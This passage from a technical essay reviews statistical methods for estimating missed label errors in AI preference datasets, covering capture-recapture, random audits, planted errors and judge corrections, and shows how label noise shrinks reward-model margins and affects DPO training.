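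Padberg's own method relies more heavily on past inspections. For each possible total, it calculates what share of the defects the reviewers would have found and how much they would have differed from one another. It then selects the totals for which these two figures are most similar to those from past inspections with known defect counts. On the eight inspections of the teaching documents, the low end of the selected range was off by 6.6% on average.

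That figure is probably too favorable, because the past inspections included other inspections of the same document and Padberg chose the low end after seeing that it worked best. For the NASA documents, the method produced no estimate that Padberg considered reliable. A developer could try a similar method with preference data, but would first need several datasets that someone had already checked almost completely.

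Another method fits a curve to the number of inspectors who found each defect, sorted from most to fewest. The point where the curve drops below one half gives the estimated total. In Padberg's comparison, this method had an average error of 13.9% on the teaching documents, compared with 21.6% for capture-recapture. On the NASA documents, its estimates ranged from 61% too low to 113% too high. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method* (Briand, El Emam and Freimut, 1998) proposed a procedure for choosing between the two methods, but a procedure like this can use only data on the defects that inspectors found, which provide little information about the ones they all missed.

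Separating easy defects from hard ones helped only partly in a 1995 experiment by Claes Wohlin and colleagues, which Briand and colleagues describe. The inspectors read a text containing 38 grammar and spelling mistakes. The usual estimate was too low. Wohlin and colleagues then split the mistakes into those that more than 40% of inspectors had found and those that fewer had found. The estimate improved but remained too low. When they put the mistakes found by only one inspector in a separate group, the estimate was too high. The result depended on how they split the mistakes, and they had no independent measure of difficulty on which to base the split.

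### How many detectors are enough?

The minimum of four inspectors comes from one small set of documents. Wildlife researchers had recommended at least five samples, and preferably seven or ten, but Briand and colleagues found no quantitative evidence for those numbers. In a ten-year review, Ahrefors and colleagues found that most evaluations of software inspections recommended the jackknife.

The recommended estimator was different for larger teams. *The effect of the number of inspectors on the defect estimates* (2008) used data from 73 inspectors and found that estimators based on sample coverage, like the one in the earlier example with 50 reviewers, suited inspections better than the jackknife. *Investigation of the Effect of the Number of Inspectors* also found that coverage estimators needed the fewest inspectors to be accurate and precise. They are therefore worth trying when many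 people have reviewed a preference dataset.

These recommendations refer to people who worked separately, so a developer can't meet them by adding similar language models. Kohli found that nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. *Beyond Consensus*, a 2025 paper about AI judges that approve too readily, tested 14 language models on labels already known to be valid or invalid. All 14 models missed the same 26% of the invalid labels, and only 2% were caught by all 14.

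Independent models of equal skill could not produce that pattern. If 14 such models together missed 26% of the invalid labels, each would catch only about 9% of them, and all 14 would almost never catch the same one. Some of the labels must have been much easier to catch than others, or the models must have shared blind spots. Either way, a developer with 14 such detectors and no known answers could easily see that they had stopped finding new errors and wrongly conclude that they had found nearly all of them.

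### Intervals that contain the truth, and intervals that don't

Inspection research offers less guidance on whether 95% intervals contain the true number 95% of the time. *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections* (Thelin, Petersson and Runeson, 2002) reported that most research until then had considered only single estimates, and used two newer experiments to examine when intervals can be trusted. A document with 20 defects also gives a noisy test, because one or two defects found by more than one inspector can change the estimate considerably.

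Theodoro's study of incomplete software logs had many more known totals. Each run contained between 316 and 353 actions from AI agents' recorded sessions, and a separate program counted all of them. Two logs recorded the actions as they happened. The components that carried these logs were shut down together and restarted 15 to 45 seconds later, so both logs tended to lose the same actions. A third list, taken from the system's final state, was unaffected by the outage but missed actions that a later action had undone or overwritten.

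| Lists compared | Runs in which the interval contained the true number | Average error | Median interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two logs | 10 of 277 | 54 actions too low | 4 actions |
| Both logs combined, and the final state | 269 of 277 | 0.5 actions too low | 32 actions |

On average, about 56 actions per run were missing from both logs, but the estimate from their overlap was only about 2. The logs agreed closely because they had missed the same actions, and this agreement made the intervals narrow.

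The third list, taken from the final state, fixed this because it missed actions for a different reason than the logs did. It was the least complete list, missing about 40% of the actions, while the two logs missed an average of 19% and 30%. But it showed 59.6% of the actions that both logs had lost and 60.4% of the others, so the outage had almost no effect on which actions it missed.

Theodoro's estimator combines the two logs into one list and applies the Lincoln-Petersen formula to that list and the final state. This is the same calculation as combining A's and B's finds and comparing them with C's. For each run, Theodoro also calculated the odds ratio that would have made the estimate exactly right. The median was 1.04, and half of the values were between 0.83 and 1.29, so these lists were close to independent. In a comparison made after the results were known, an interval that allowed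 for odds ratios between 1 and 1.5 contained the true number in 271 runs.

Theodoro planned 300 runs but excluded 23 for technical faults, most of them near times when the laptop running the experiment went to sleep or was low on battery. If all 23 count as failures, the success rate is 269 out of 300, and the data no longer show that it exceeds the 90% target. Twenty of the excluded runs left a complete record, and the interval contained the true number in 19 of them.

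The runs were also not fully independent, since each used 24 sessions from the same pool of 72. Theodoro tested one system with one kind of outage, designed the tasks so that the final state would hide about two fifths of the actions, and chose the estimator after a pilot on the same system. The study therefore shows that the method can work under favorable conditions, but not how often a developer will have them.

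### Failures that leave no sign

In earlier studies with simulated losses, Theodoro deliberately broke the method's assumptions. When three logs lost records independently, the interval contained the true number about 95% of the time. Theodoro then made losses 20% more likely for actions that could not be seen in the final state. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, but it was hardly any wider, and nothing else in the output would have warned a user.

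Moderate dependence was more dangerous than stronger dependence because the results still looked precise. Stronger dependence was easier to notice because when those losses were 80% more likely, the average interval widened from 39 actions to about 1,900. These wider intervals contained the true number 91% of the time.

In another simulation, Theodoro let the quality of logging vary between sessions, so that all three logs were good for some sessions and bad for others. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time. This simulation resembles preference data more closely, because errors in some preference pairs are hard for every reviewer to find.

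### Estimates for AI judges and security audits

The closest use to counting wrong preference labels is a 2026 code repository by Parit Kansal, which applies capture-recapture to label errors found by AI judges. According to Theodoro, the intervals were valid but too wide to improve on a raw count. An interval as wide as the earlier one, which ran from 1,169 to 6,936 errors, is of little use even if it is valid, whereas a raw count of confirmed errors at least gives a firm minimum.

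Theodoro's two-log test produced narrow intervals that almost always missed the true value, while the intervals from Kansal's judges contained it but were too wide to be useful.

Daishiro Hirashima's 2026 preprint on a system called VSAT uses capture-recapture to estimate the completeness of a language model's security audit of a web application. The model examines the application through several "lenses", each treated as a separate detector. Specialized lenses would tend to make the estimated number of flaws too high, while blind spots shared by all the lenses would make it too low. Finding out which effect is larger would require a test on an application with a known list of flaws.

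Takamatsu and colleagues faced the same uncertainty in an earlier study, before they tested the method against a complete index. They searched for links between parts of a large proof in two ways, by label and by name. Only 21.4% of the links found by label were also found by name. They could treat the resulting estimate only as a rough guide. Authors usually cite by either label or name, which makes the estimate too high, while some links are easier to find than others, which makes it too low.

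### Which results carry over to preference data?

None of these tests used preference pairs. The inspection studies come closest to the work of human reviewers, since people read text and looked for faults. The documents had few defects, so chance affected the estimates more than it would in a dataset with hundreds of errors. But if the estimates tend to be too low because the same defects are hard for everyone to find, a larger dataset would not correct that.

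The true shortfall in the inspection studies may have been even larger. The known defects in the NASA documents were those somebody had found during later development, so any defect that nobody noticed is missing from both the estimates and the total used to judge them. False alarms could not raise the estimates, because the experimenters counted only finds that matched a known defect. Reviewers of preference data do raise false alarms, and any that survive adjudication could partly cancel the underestimate, but a developer can't assume the two errors are the same size.

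Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, argued that capture-recapture models needed testing on naturally occurring defects before anyone used them in real development. They used two inspections of requirements documents that students had written for an actual project. Ahrefors and colleagues concluded that the field had produced many evaluations but too few reports of practical use. For preference data, both are scarce.

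Theodoro's success rates are unlikely to carry over from software logs to reviewers. In the logs, every action had an exact identity, a program had the true count, and the outage had nothing to do with whether an action was later undone. A human reviewer and an AI critic aren't as independent, since a subtle factual error may be hard for both to catch. Still, the comparison suggests that a developer with two AI critics and one human reviewer could sensibly combine the critics' finds into one list and compare it with the human's, instead of comparing the critics with each other.

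In any test on preference data, the "true" number of errors would come from people's judgments. In Cecil and Freedman's study, an estimate of 650 errors would be 6% too low by the medical experts' count and 9% too high by the fact-checkers'. A test can't measure an estimator's accuracy more precisely than the people who set the true count agree with each other. Chung and colleagues' tests with crowd workers had clearer answers, because two restaurant listings either describe the same place or they don't.

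A test can also make the method look better than it is if the adjudicators share the detectors' blind spots. In the earlier example, 300 of the 700 wrong labels sounded right to both A and B, and the estimate was 400. Adjudicators who also accepted those 300 labels would count 400 errors, so the estimate would appear perfect.

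## When do random audits or planted errors work better?

A developer who doubts that detectors A and B are independent can check some of the pairs that neither of them identified as wrong. In the invented dataset, A and B have found 260 errors, which leaves 9,740 pairs. Suppose a panel of experts re-labels a random sample of 500 of these and finds 7 errors. Scaling up gives:

missed errors = 9,740 × 7 / 500 ≈ 136

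The 95% interval runs from about 66 to 279. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate of 140 is almost the same as the audit's estimate, but the audit doesn't depend on how A and B are related, because the 500 pairs were chosen at random. If A and B had missed 700 errors, as they would with an odds ratio (w) of 5, the sample should have contained about 36 of them.

The audit therefore puts limits on w, which the overlap between A and B could not do. The number of missed errors is w × 140, so the interval of 66 to 279 means w is between about 0.5 and 2. At ten minutes a pair and $130 an hour, the audit would cost about $10,800, compared with $211,000 for checking all 9,740 pairs.

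### When the panel makes mistakes

Random sampling does not help the panel recognize errors. If the panel finds only 70% of the errors in its sample, the developer should divide the estimate and its interval by 0.7, which gives about 195 missed errors and an interval of 95 to 398. The 70% must be the panel's detection rate for errors that A and B missed. Those errors are probably harder than average, so a panel that catches 70% of ordinary errors may catch far fewer of them.

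False alarms matter even more when errors are rare. If the panel wrongly reversed 1% of correct labels, that alone would produce about 5 "errors" in a sample of 500, so most of the 7 could be false alarms. A second panel could find out by checking only those 7 pairs.

### Rare errors need large samples

The precision of an audit depends mainly on the number of errors it finds. For a 95% margin of plus or minus r, as a share of the estimate, the number of pairs to check is roughly:

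3.84 × (1 − p) / (p × r²)

Here p is the share of the remaining labels that are wrong. For a very large dataset, this gives:

| Share of remaining labels that are wrong | Pairs to check for ±50% | Pairs to check for ±25% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 290 | 1,170 |
| 1.4% | 1,080 | 4,330 |
| 0.5% | 3,060 | 12,200 |
| 0.1% | 15,400 | 61,400 |

The 9,740 remaining pairs would need slightly smaller samples, about 970 and 3,000, because each sample would cover a sizable share of them. Even if a sample of 500 contains no errors, up to about 0.6% of the labels, or 58, could still be wrong.

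A developer can get a more precise estimate from the same number of checks by sampling more heavily from pairs that are likely to contain missed errors. Suppose 1,740 of the remaining pairs have long responses and contain 100 of the 136 missed errors. A simple random sample of 500 would include about 89 of these pairs. Checking 215 of them and 285 of the others, then scaling up each group's error count separately, would lower the standard error from about 51 errors to 42.

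*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) recommends a pilot round to learn where the uncertainty is greatest. Every item must keep some chance of selection, because an audit can't find errors in items it excludes. The gain from varying the sampling rate was small in the paper's simulations, where sampling every item at the same rate gave a variance only 7.7% higher than the ideal allocation.

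They also tested recalculating the interval after every new item, which a developer might do to stop the audit as soon as the result looks clear. In 200 simulated audits, the usual 95% interval contained the true value at every check only 53.5% of the time. An interval designed for repeated checks did so 99.5% of the time, but was wider. A developer should either use this kind of interval or fix the sample size in advance.

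### Planted errors

Another option is to insert errors on purpose and count how many the detectors find. If they find the same share of the real errors, then:

real errors = real errors found × errors planted / planted errors found

Suppose a developer plants 100 errors, and raters A and B together find 65 of them. They also find 260 real errors between them, so the estimated total of real errors is 260 × 100 / 65 = 400. Accounting only for chance variation in the planted sample, the interval is about 353 to 471. A and B don't have to be independent, because the developer measures their combined detection rate directly.

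The method depends on planted errors being as hard to find as real ones. If the planted errors were too easy and A and B found 85 of them, the estimated total would be 306, and the estimated number missed would fall from 140 to 46. If the planted errors were too hard and A and B found only 45, the estimated total would be 578. OpenAI's planted bugs, for example, were harder for people to find than the bugs raters had caught in normal work.

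Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, trace the practice of planting errors to work by Mills in 1972. They say people tend to plant errors that are simple to define, and cite evidence that the method has worked for easy errors but not for difficult ones. The mix of errors also matters, because detection rates vary by type. In an experiment they describe, people noticed a number stored as text only 15% of the time, while spreadsheet-checking programs flagged it 82% of the time. When a formula left out a variable, the figures were 58% and 18%.

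Aurigemma and Panko used spreadsheets with mistakes that students had made naturally. People found about as many of these as in studies with planted errors, but the two error-checking programs tested were "almost useless". In an earlier study, the two best programs had caught at least 80% of planted errors. Those were different programs, so planting may not explain the whole gap, but a developer can't assume that planted errors are as realistic a test for an AI critic as for a human reviewer.

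Software testing gives conflicting evidence. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) tested fuzzers, which look for crashes by feeding unusual inputs to software, on programs containing both planted bugs and known natural ones. The fuzzers found none of the natural bugs, partly because some of those bugs appear only under settings the experiment did not use.

*Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) is more optimistic. It makes every possible small change of certain kinds to a program and argues that the number of changes nobody detects closely tracks the number of real defects left. But it calls this an ordinal measure, which can rank programs by how many defects remain but can't give the number. The argument also relies on the hypothesis that tests which catch simple faults will catch complex ones.

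*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) doubts that anyone could ensure planted faults in an image-recognition model were as difficult as real ones. Preference data present a similar problem. Reversing the label on a clear-cut pair imitates a slip, but we learn little from it about errors like the false claim about Japanese etiquette. Imitating those would require writing a false statement that sounds right to most reviewers. A developer could instead reuse real errors found in a random audit of another dataset.

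### Using a random sample as one of the lists

A random sample can also serve as one of the two lists in capture-recapture. Robert Lyles and colleagues call this an anchor-stream design. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) calls it "the only sure-fire way" to make two lists independent in practice.

Suppose the panel re-labels a random 1,000 of all 10,000 pairs without knowing what A and B found. If the dataset contains 400 errors, the sample should include about 26 of the 260 known errors and 14 new ones. The developer can then estimate the total in three ways:

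| Method | Calculation | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample alone | 10,000 × 40 / 1,000 | 400 | 59 |
| Lincoln-Petersen | 260 × 40 / 26 | 400 | 41 |
| Anchor stream | 260 + 14 × 9,740 / 974 | 400 | 35 |

The anchor-stream estimate counts the known errors once and scales up only the new ones, using the 974 sampled pairs that were not known errors, with the same calculation as in the random audit. This estimate is more precise than one from the sample alone because chance no longer affects the count of the 260 known errors. To get a standard error of 35 without A's and B's lists, the panel would have to check about 2,350 pairs. Lincoln-Petersen is less precise because it uses the overlap to estimate what share of the errors the sample covers, although the developer already knows that the panel checked 10% of the pairs.

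*Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gain in simulations with 10,000 people, 500 of them ill. The first list contained about 38% of the cases, and the random sample covered 10% of the population. The estimates had a standard deviation of 52 for the anchor-stream method, 65 for the random sample alone and 89 for Chapman's version of Lincoln-Petersen.

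They also estimated how many of 1,029 breast cancer patients in Atlanta had a recurrence. Hospital reports had identified 64, and a review of 200 randomly chosen patients found 31, of whom 12 were already on the hospital list. The anchor-stream estimate was 161.5, with an interval of 130 to 204. The interval was 113 to 206 using the random sample alone and 120 to 263 using Chapman's formula.

The example also shows that careful reviewers can disagree. For three patients in the sample, an earlier check had confirmed a recurrence, but the sample review found none. The analysis treated the sample review as correct.

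*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) lists several requirements for an anchor stream. The sample must not influence who appears on the other list, almost everyone selected must take part, and the test must make no mistakes. In an audit of preference data, a panel that skips difficult pairs would cause the same problem as people declining to take part.

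Including known errors in the panel's sample helps test the last requirement. Suppose the panel finds only 70% of errors, so it identifies about 18 of the 26 known errors and 10 of the 14 others. The anchor-stream estimate falls to 360, but Lincoln-Petersen gives 260 × 28 / 18, or 404, because the panel's misses largely cancel out. A large gap between the two estimates therefore suggests that the panel is missing errors. The misses cancel out only if the panel is equally likely to find known and unknown errors, and the unknown ones are probably harder to find.

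The detectors' lists can also contain false alarms. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses the random sample to estimate precision, the share of reports that are correct. Hospitals reported 83 recurrences, some of them false. Of the 17 reported patients in the random sample, 14 had really had a recurrence, so the estimated precision was 82%. Multiplying 83 by this share gives about 68 real recurrences, and scaling up those that the hospitals missed adds about 88, for a total of 156. Chapman's formula, with no correction for false reports, gave 178.

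In simulations with 100 real cases and a 10% sample, the hospital-style list became less useful as its precision fell. At 72% precision, adding the list reduced the estimate's standard deviation from 28.6 to 23.6. At 33% precision, it reduced it only from 28.4 to 28.1. At that lower precision, Chapman's formula gave an average of 303 cases, while the corrected estimates averaged close to the true 100.

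Ge and colleagues also show that a developer can merge any number of detectors into one list and compare that list with the random sample, however strongly the detectors depend on each other. Ten similar AI critics would no longer bias the estimate, though they would still miss many of the same errors.

### Correcting an AI judge's count

Checking an AI critic's flags is expensive when many are false. If a developer knows the critic's detection rate and false alarm rate, a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 can correct the raw count:

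share of wrong labels = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose B flags 300 of the 10,000 pairs, finds 50% of the errors and wrongly flags 1.04% of the correct labels. The estimated error rate is (0.03 − 0.0104) / (0.5 − 0.0104) = 0.04, or 400 errors.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply the formula to language models that grade answers. They use a calibration set labeled by people to measure how often the judge accepts correct answers and how often it rejects incorrect ones, and include the uncertainty of both rates in the confidence interval. They simulated a judge with rates of 90% and 70%, respectively, and 200 calibration examples. The corrected intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals based on the raw count almost never did.

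Label errors are a harder case because they are rare. If a developer measured B's false alarm rate on 500 correct pairs and found 5 false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.3%. The estimated number of errors would then range from about 520 down to 140, and the low estimate is below the 200 that B found.

Lee and colleagues also work out when correcting a judge is more precise than estimating the answer directly from the same number of human labels. With 4% of labels wrong, a judge that is equally accurate on wrong and correct labels would have to be right about 96.6% of the time for correction to be more precise. B is much less accurate than that on the wrong labels, and correcting its count would give about twice the variance of counting the errors in a random calibration set.

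One advantage of the formula is that it still works if the calibration set has a different share of errors from the main dataset, provided the judge's two rates stay the same. A developer could therefore include many known errors in the calibration set, but the rates often change with the material.

Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three judges that assessed AI agents' work on websites. The judges recognized 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of records, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Ameur and colleagues also ran a simulation with four agents. Correcting every agent with the same rates produced errors of up to 24.5 percentage points, while estimates that used a random human audit were off by less than 0.3 points on average.

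Two studies of real models found similar problems. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared old and new versions of coding agents. Correcting the new version's score with rates measured on the old version raised the error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions. The first was 4.8 points more accurate, but a correction that used the same rates for both put it 33 points behind. The judge was barely better than chance on the first model's answers, and the correction formula magnifies any mistake in the rates when its denominator is small.

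For preference data, a developer should measure a critic's rates on pairs from the same dataset, because rates measured on short factual answers may not apply to long ones.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference also combines an AI judge's verdicts with a small set of human labels, but it corrects for the judge's average mistake instead of its two error rates. Suppose B flags 3% of all pairs. In a random sample of 1,000, B flags 30 pairs and the panel finds 40 errors, so B's rate is 1 percentage point too low. The corrected rate is 3% + 1% = 4%, or 400 errors in all 10,000 pairs.

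With these numbers, the standard error is about 52, compared with 59 for the panel's sample alone. A later version, PPI++, gives B's verdicts less weight when B is less accurate, which reduces the standard error to about 49. If B were useless, its weight would fall to zero and the result would depend on the human labels alone.

Li explains that a judge whose verdicts correlate with the truth at ρ can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1 / (1 − ρ²). For B, this limit is about 1.46, so 1,000 labels with the judge would be as informative as at most about 1,460 without it. In Li's comparison of coding agents, using the judge narrowed the interval by only 5% when 80 tasks had labels.

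Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these corrections on real human preferences. They used two OpenAI models as judges to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to three other models, with human labels for 10% of the comparisons. The average 90% interval was 76 to 96 percentage points wide with the Rogan-Gladen formula, 35 to 44 with the original prediction-powered method, and 27 to 30 with PPI++.

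The 41 to 49 human labels in each sample would alone give an interval of about 24 to 26 points by the usual formula. The judges were too weak to add anything useful. The method also gives correct results only if the human labels come from a random sample of the data. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put the first model ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8.

### Choosing a design

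For the invented dataset, a random audit is the best next step after A and B have finished. About 1.4% of the remaining labels are wrong, so 500 checks are enough to rule out strong dependence. If only 0.1% were wrong, estimating the error rate to within 50% in a very large dataset would take about 15,400 checks and cost about $330,000. Capture-recapture or planted errors might then be the only affordable options, and the developer would have to report a range that allows for the method's assumptions.

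Planted errors are also useful alongside an audit, because they can reveal when a panel misses too many errors. The costs below exclude A's and B's reviews and the checking of their flags.

| Design | Extra cost | Main assumption | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-recapture | None | A and B find errors independently, and the same errors are not hard for both | Shared blind spots make the total too low, often with a narrow interval |
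| Random audit | About $10,800 for 500 pairs | The panel recognizes the errors in its sample | Rare errors lead to wide intervals, and the panel's own blind spots remain |
| Planted errors | Expert time to create realistic errors | Planted errors are as hard to find as real ones | Easy planted errors make the total too low, and hard ones make it too high |
| Anchor stream | About $21,700 for 1,000 pairs | The sample is random, and the panel judges it correctly without seeing the flags | Errors the panel misses make the total too low |
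| Rogan-Gladen correction | Human labels for both correct and wrong pairs | The critic's two rates are the same in the calibration set and the dataset | A small mistake in the false alarm rate can change the total by hundreds |
| Prediction-powered inference | Human labels for a random sample | The sample comes from the same dataset, and its labels are correct | A weak critic saves few or no labels |

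## What do the estimates say about the quality of a reward model?

A developer who corrects the 260 known errors in the invented dataset still trains the reward model on data that contain the errors detectors A and B both missed. If they missed 140 errors, 1.4% of the 10,000 labels are still wrong. If A and B tend to miss the same errors, with an odds ratio of 5, they missed 700, and 7% of the labels are still wrong. The share of labels that are still wrong is the noise rate, e.

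Many flaws do not change which response is better, so a developer who has counted missed flaws must still estimate how many of them made a preference label wrong. If reviewers missed flaws in 700 pairs, and noticing the flaw would reverse the preference in a fifth of those pairs, then 140 labels are wrong. The developer can estimate that fraction from the flaws reviewers found, but missed flaws may be less serious and reverse fewer preferences.

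### How a reward model turns choices into scores

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. As Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, explain, the Bradley-Terry model assumes that every response has a hidden score. The larger the gap between two scores, the more often people choose the response with the higher one. If the margin is the first response's score minus the second's, the probability that a rater prefers the first is:

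P = 1 / (1 + exp(−margin))

A margin of 0 gives 50%, a margin of 2.2 gives 90% and a margin of 4.6 gives 99%.

During training, each pair adds a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability that the reward model gives to the stored choice. The penalty is 0.11 when P is 0.9 and 2.30 when P is 0.1. A wrong label that contradicts what the model has learned from other pairs therefore has a large penalty, and training reduces that penalty by raising the wrong answer's score relative to the better answer's.

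Now suppose that every label has the same chance, e, of being reversed. If raters who made no errors would prefer the first response with probability P, the stored labels favor it with probability:

(1 − e) × P + e × (1 − P) = (1 − 2e) × P + e

Even if everyone would prefer the first response (P = 1), the stored labels favor it only a fraction 1 − e of the time. The largest margin the data support is therefore log((1 − e) / e), which is 4.25 at 1.4% noise and 2.59 at 7%.

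| True preference for the better response | Margin without noise | Margin at 1.4% noise | Margin at 7% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.08 | 1.69 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 3.72 | 2.46 |
| 100% | No limit | 4.25 | 2.59 |

With enough data, random reversals do not change which response gets the higher score unless e reaches 50%, but they shrink the score margin more for clear preferences than for close ones. Without noise, the margin for a 99% preference is 2.1 times the margin for a 90% preference. At 7% noise, it is only 1.5 times as large, so training a model on these scores does less to discourage very bad responses in particular.

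### Wrong labels in the test set

Developers usually test a reward model on pairs that they kept out of training, and count how often it gives the preferred response the higher score. If raters labeled the test pairs in the same way, those labels are wrong at the same rate. A model with a true accuracy of a then has a measured accuracy of:

a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

A reward model that is right 90% of the time would score 88.9% if 1.4% of the labels were wrong, and 84.4% if 7% were wrong. At 7%, a perfect model would score 93%, and a 2-point difference between two models would shrink to about 1.7 points.

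A developer can estimate a reward model's true accuracy from its measured accuracy, but the result depends on e, the estimated rate of missed errors. If the measured accuracy is 88%, the true accuracy is 89.1% when e is 1.4% and 94.2% when e is 7%.

Both calculations assume that the reward model's mistakes are unrelated to the raters' mistakes. A model trained on the same raters' labels may well have learned their mistakes, and the test then counts those mistakes as correct answers. If 7% of the test labels are wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 90% could score as high as 97% if it shared all the raters' errors, or as low as 83% if it shared none. Correcting the test labels is safer than correcting the score, and for 500 test pairs it would cost about as much as the earlier audit.

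### Adjusting the training for the noise rate

A developer can also use the noise rate during training. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) shows how to do this for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response by how much more likely the model has become to write it since training began. The adjustment, called robust DPO, works for ordinary reward models too.

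Let L be the penalty for the label as stored and R the penalty for the same label reversed. Robust DPO replaces L with:

[(1 − e) × L − e × R] / (1 − 2e)

Subtracting some of the reversed penalty cancels the effect of wrong labels on average. The stored label is correct with probability 1 − e, and in that case the formula applies as written. If the label is wrong, L and R swap. When we average the two cases, weighted by their probabilities, the terms with the penalty for the wrong label cancel, leaving exactly the penalty for the correct label.

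Label noise makes learning less efficient. Chowdhury and colleagues show that when a fraction e of the labels is wrong, robust DPO needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as much data as ordinary DPO needs with clean labels. That is about 6% more data at 1.4% noise and 35% more at 7%, but 25 times as much at 40%.

The tests of the method used GPT-2 Large, an old and small language model, trained to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs with about 40% of the labels reversed. A separate program scored the reviews. The average score was 0.99 with robust DPO, the same as DPO with clean labels, and 0.88 with ordinary DPO. Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the noisy pairs gave an average of 0.78 with an ordinary reward model and 0.94 with the robust version, compared with 0.99 with clean labels.

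In that test, the researchers knew the noise rate because they had added the noise themselves. For HH-RLHF, they tried four rates from 10% to 40% and chose 10% because it gave the best accuracy on test pairs. The 10% is therefore a useful setting rather than a measurement of the error rate, especially since the test labels came from the same raters.

An estimate from capture-recapture or an audit could supply the rate instead, but it may be wrong. If the stored labels favor a response with probability Q and the developer assumes a noise rate of e′, the adjusted training aims for a probability of:

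(Q − e′) / (1 − 2e′)

This has the same form as the Rogan-Gladen correction for an AI critic's count. For a pair with a true preference of 90%, it gives:

| Actual noise rate | Assumed noise rate | Preference the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 7% | 90.0% |
| 7% | 1.4% | 85.4% |
| 1.4% | 7% | 95.2% |

Assuming too low a rate leaves some of the noise in place, but assuming too high a rate is riskier because it can make training increase the margin without limit. In the last row, this would happen for any true preference above about 94%, because the result would be above 100%. If the estimate is a wide range, the low end is the safer setting.

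*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) applies a similar correction to reinforcement learning, where the rewards are sometimes wrong. A mistake in the assumed noise rates rescales a term in the update. If the true rate is 7% in both directions, assuming 1.4% would multiply that term by 1.13. The experiments use the same rates for every prompt, and the paper leaves rates that vary between prompts to future work.

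### Experiments with random errors

Wu's choice-blindness experiment showed that people rarely notice swapped preferences. Wu also trained two small reward models (86 million and 2 billion parameters) on HH-RLHF after swapping up to 50% of the labels.

Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and its accuracy stayed above 61% when Wu swapped 30%. Its margins shrank much faster, halving at about 16% swapped labels, while the larger model's margins halved at about 33%. Similarly, in the Bradley-Terry calculation, 16% noise reduces the margin for a 90% preference from 2.20 to about 1.2.

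Individual rankings changed more than accuracy did. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. With 30% swapped, it ranked 20% of them differently. The correlation between its scores and length also rose from 0.16 to 0.29.

To see how this affects the choice of responses, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model select the best. The model trained on the original labels then scored the selected responses. The benefit of selection shrank as the share of swapped labels rose, and disappeared at 50%. Yet every reward model, including the one with 50% swapped, gave its own selections higher scores when it had more responses to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would think selection was working.

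The original HH-RLHF labels already contain errors, so Wu's 0% condition includes some wrong labels. If 15% of the original labels were wrong, swapping 10% of all labels at random would raise the noise rate to 22%.

Afsharrad and colleagues tested a newer, larger model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on labels with seven levels, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. They replaced some labels with random ones and measured accuracy on two sets of test pairs, RewardBench and RM-Bench. A random label reverses a clear preference three times out of seven, so replacing 25% of the labels reverses only about 11% of clear preferences.

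| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed (approximate) | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

An older study, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), found much larger effects on the final language model. Gao, Alon and Metzler used a large reward model as the source of correct preferences, added known amounts of noise, and trained a 770-million-parameter language model. They measured its win rate, the share of prompts on which the large reward model scored its response higher than the response from the same model before preference training.

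Adding 10 percentage points of label noise cut the win rate by up to 30 points, but only when more than 40% of the labels were wrong. Below 30% noise, the same increase cut the win rate by less than 10 points, and training still helped even at 45% noise. Other researchers often repeat the 30-point figure.

None of these experiments tested a noise rate as low as 1.4%. Their results at 5% to 11% suggest that the difference between 140 and 700 missed errors would affect accuracy only modestly if the errors were random. The difference would matter more if the developer relied on the size of the margins.

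### Can training find the errors by itself?

Newer methods estimate which labels are wrong while the model trains, so the developer does not need to supply a noise rate. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collective Preference Optimization*, estimate how reliable each rater is. If a rater's labels are correct with probability η, and the model gives the stored choice a probability of P, the chance that the label is correct is:

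P × η / [P × η + (1 − P) × (1 − η)]

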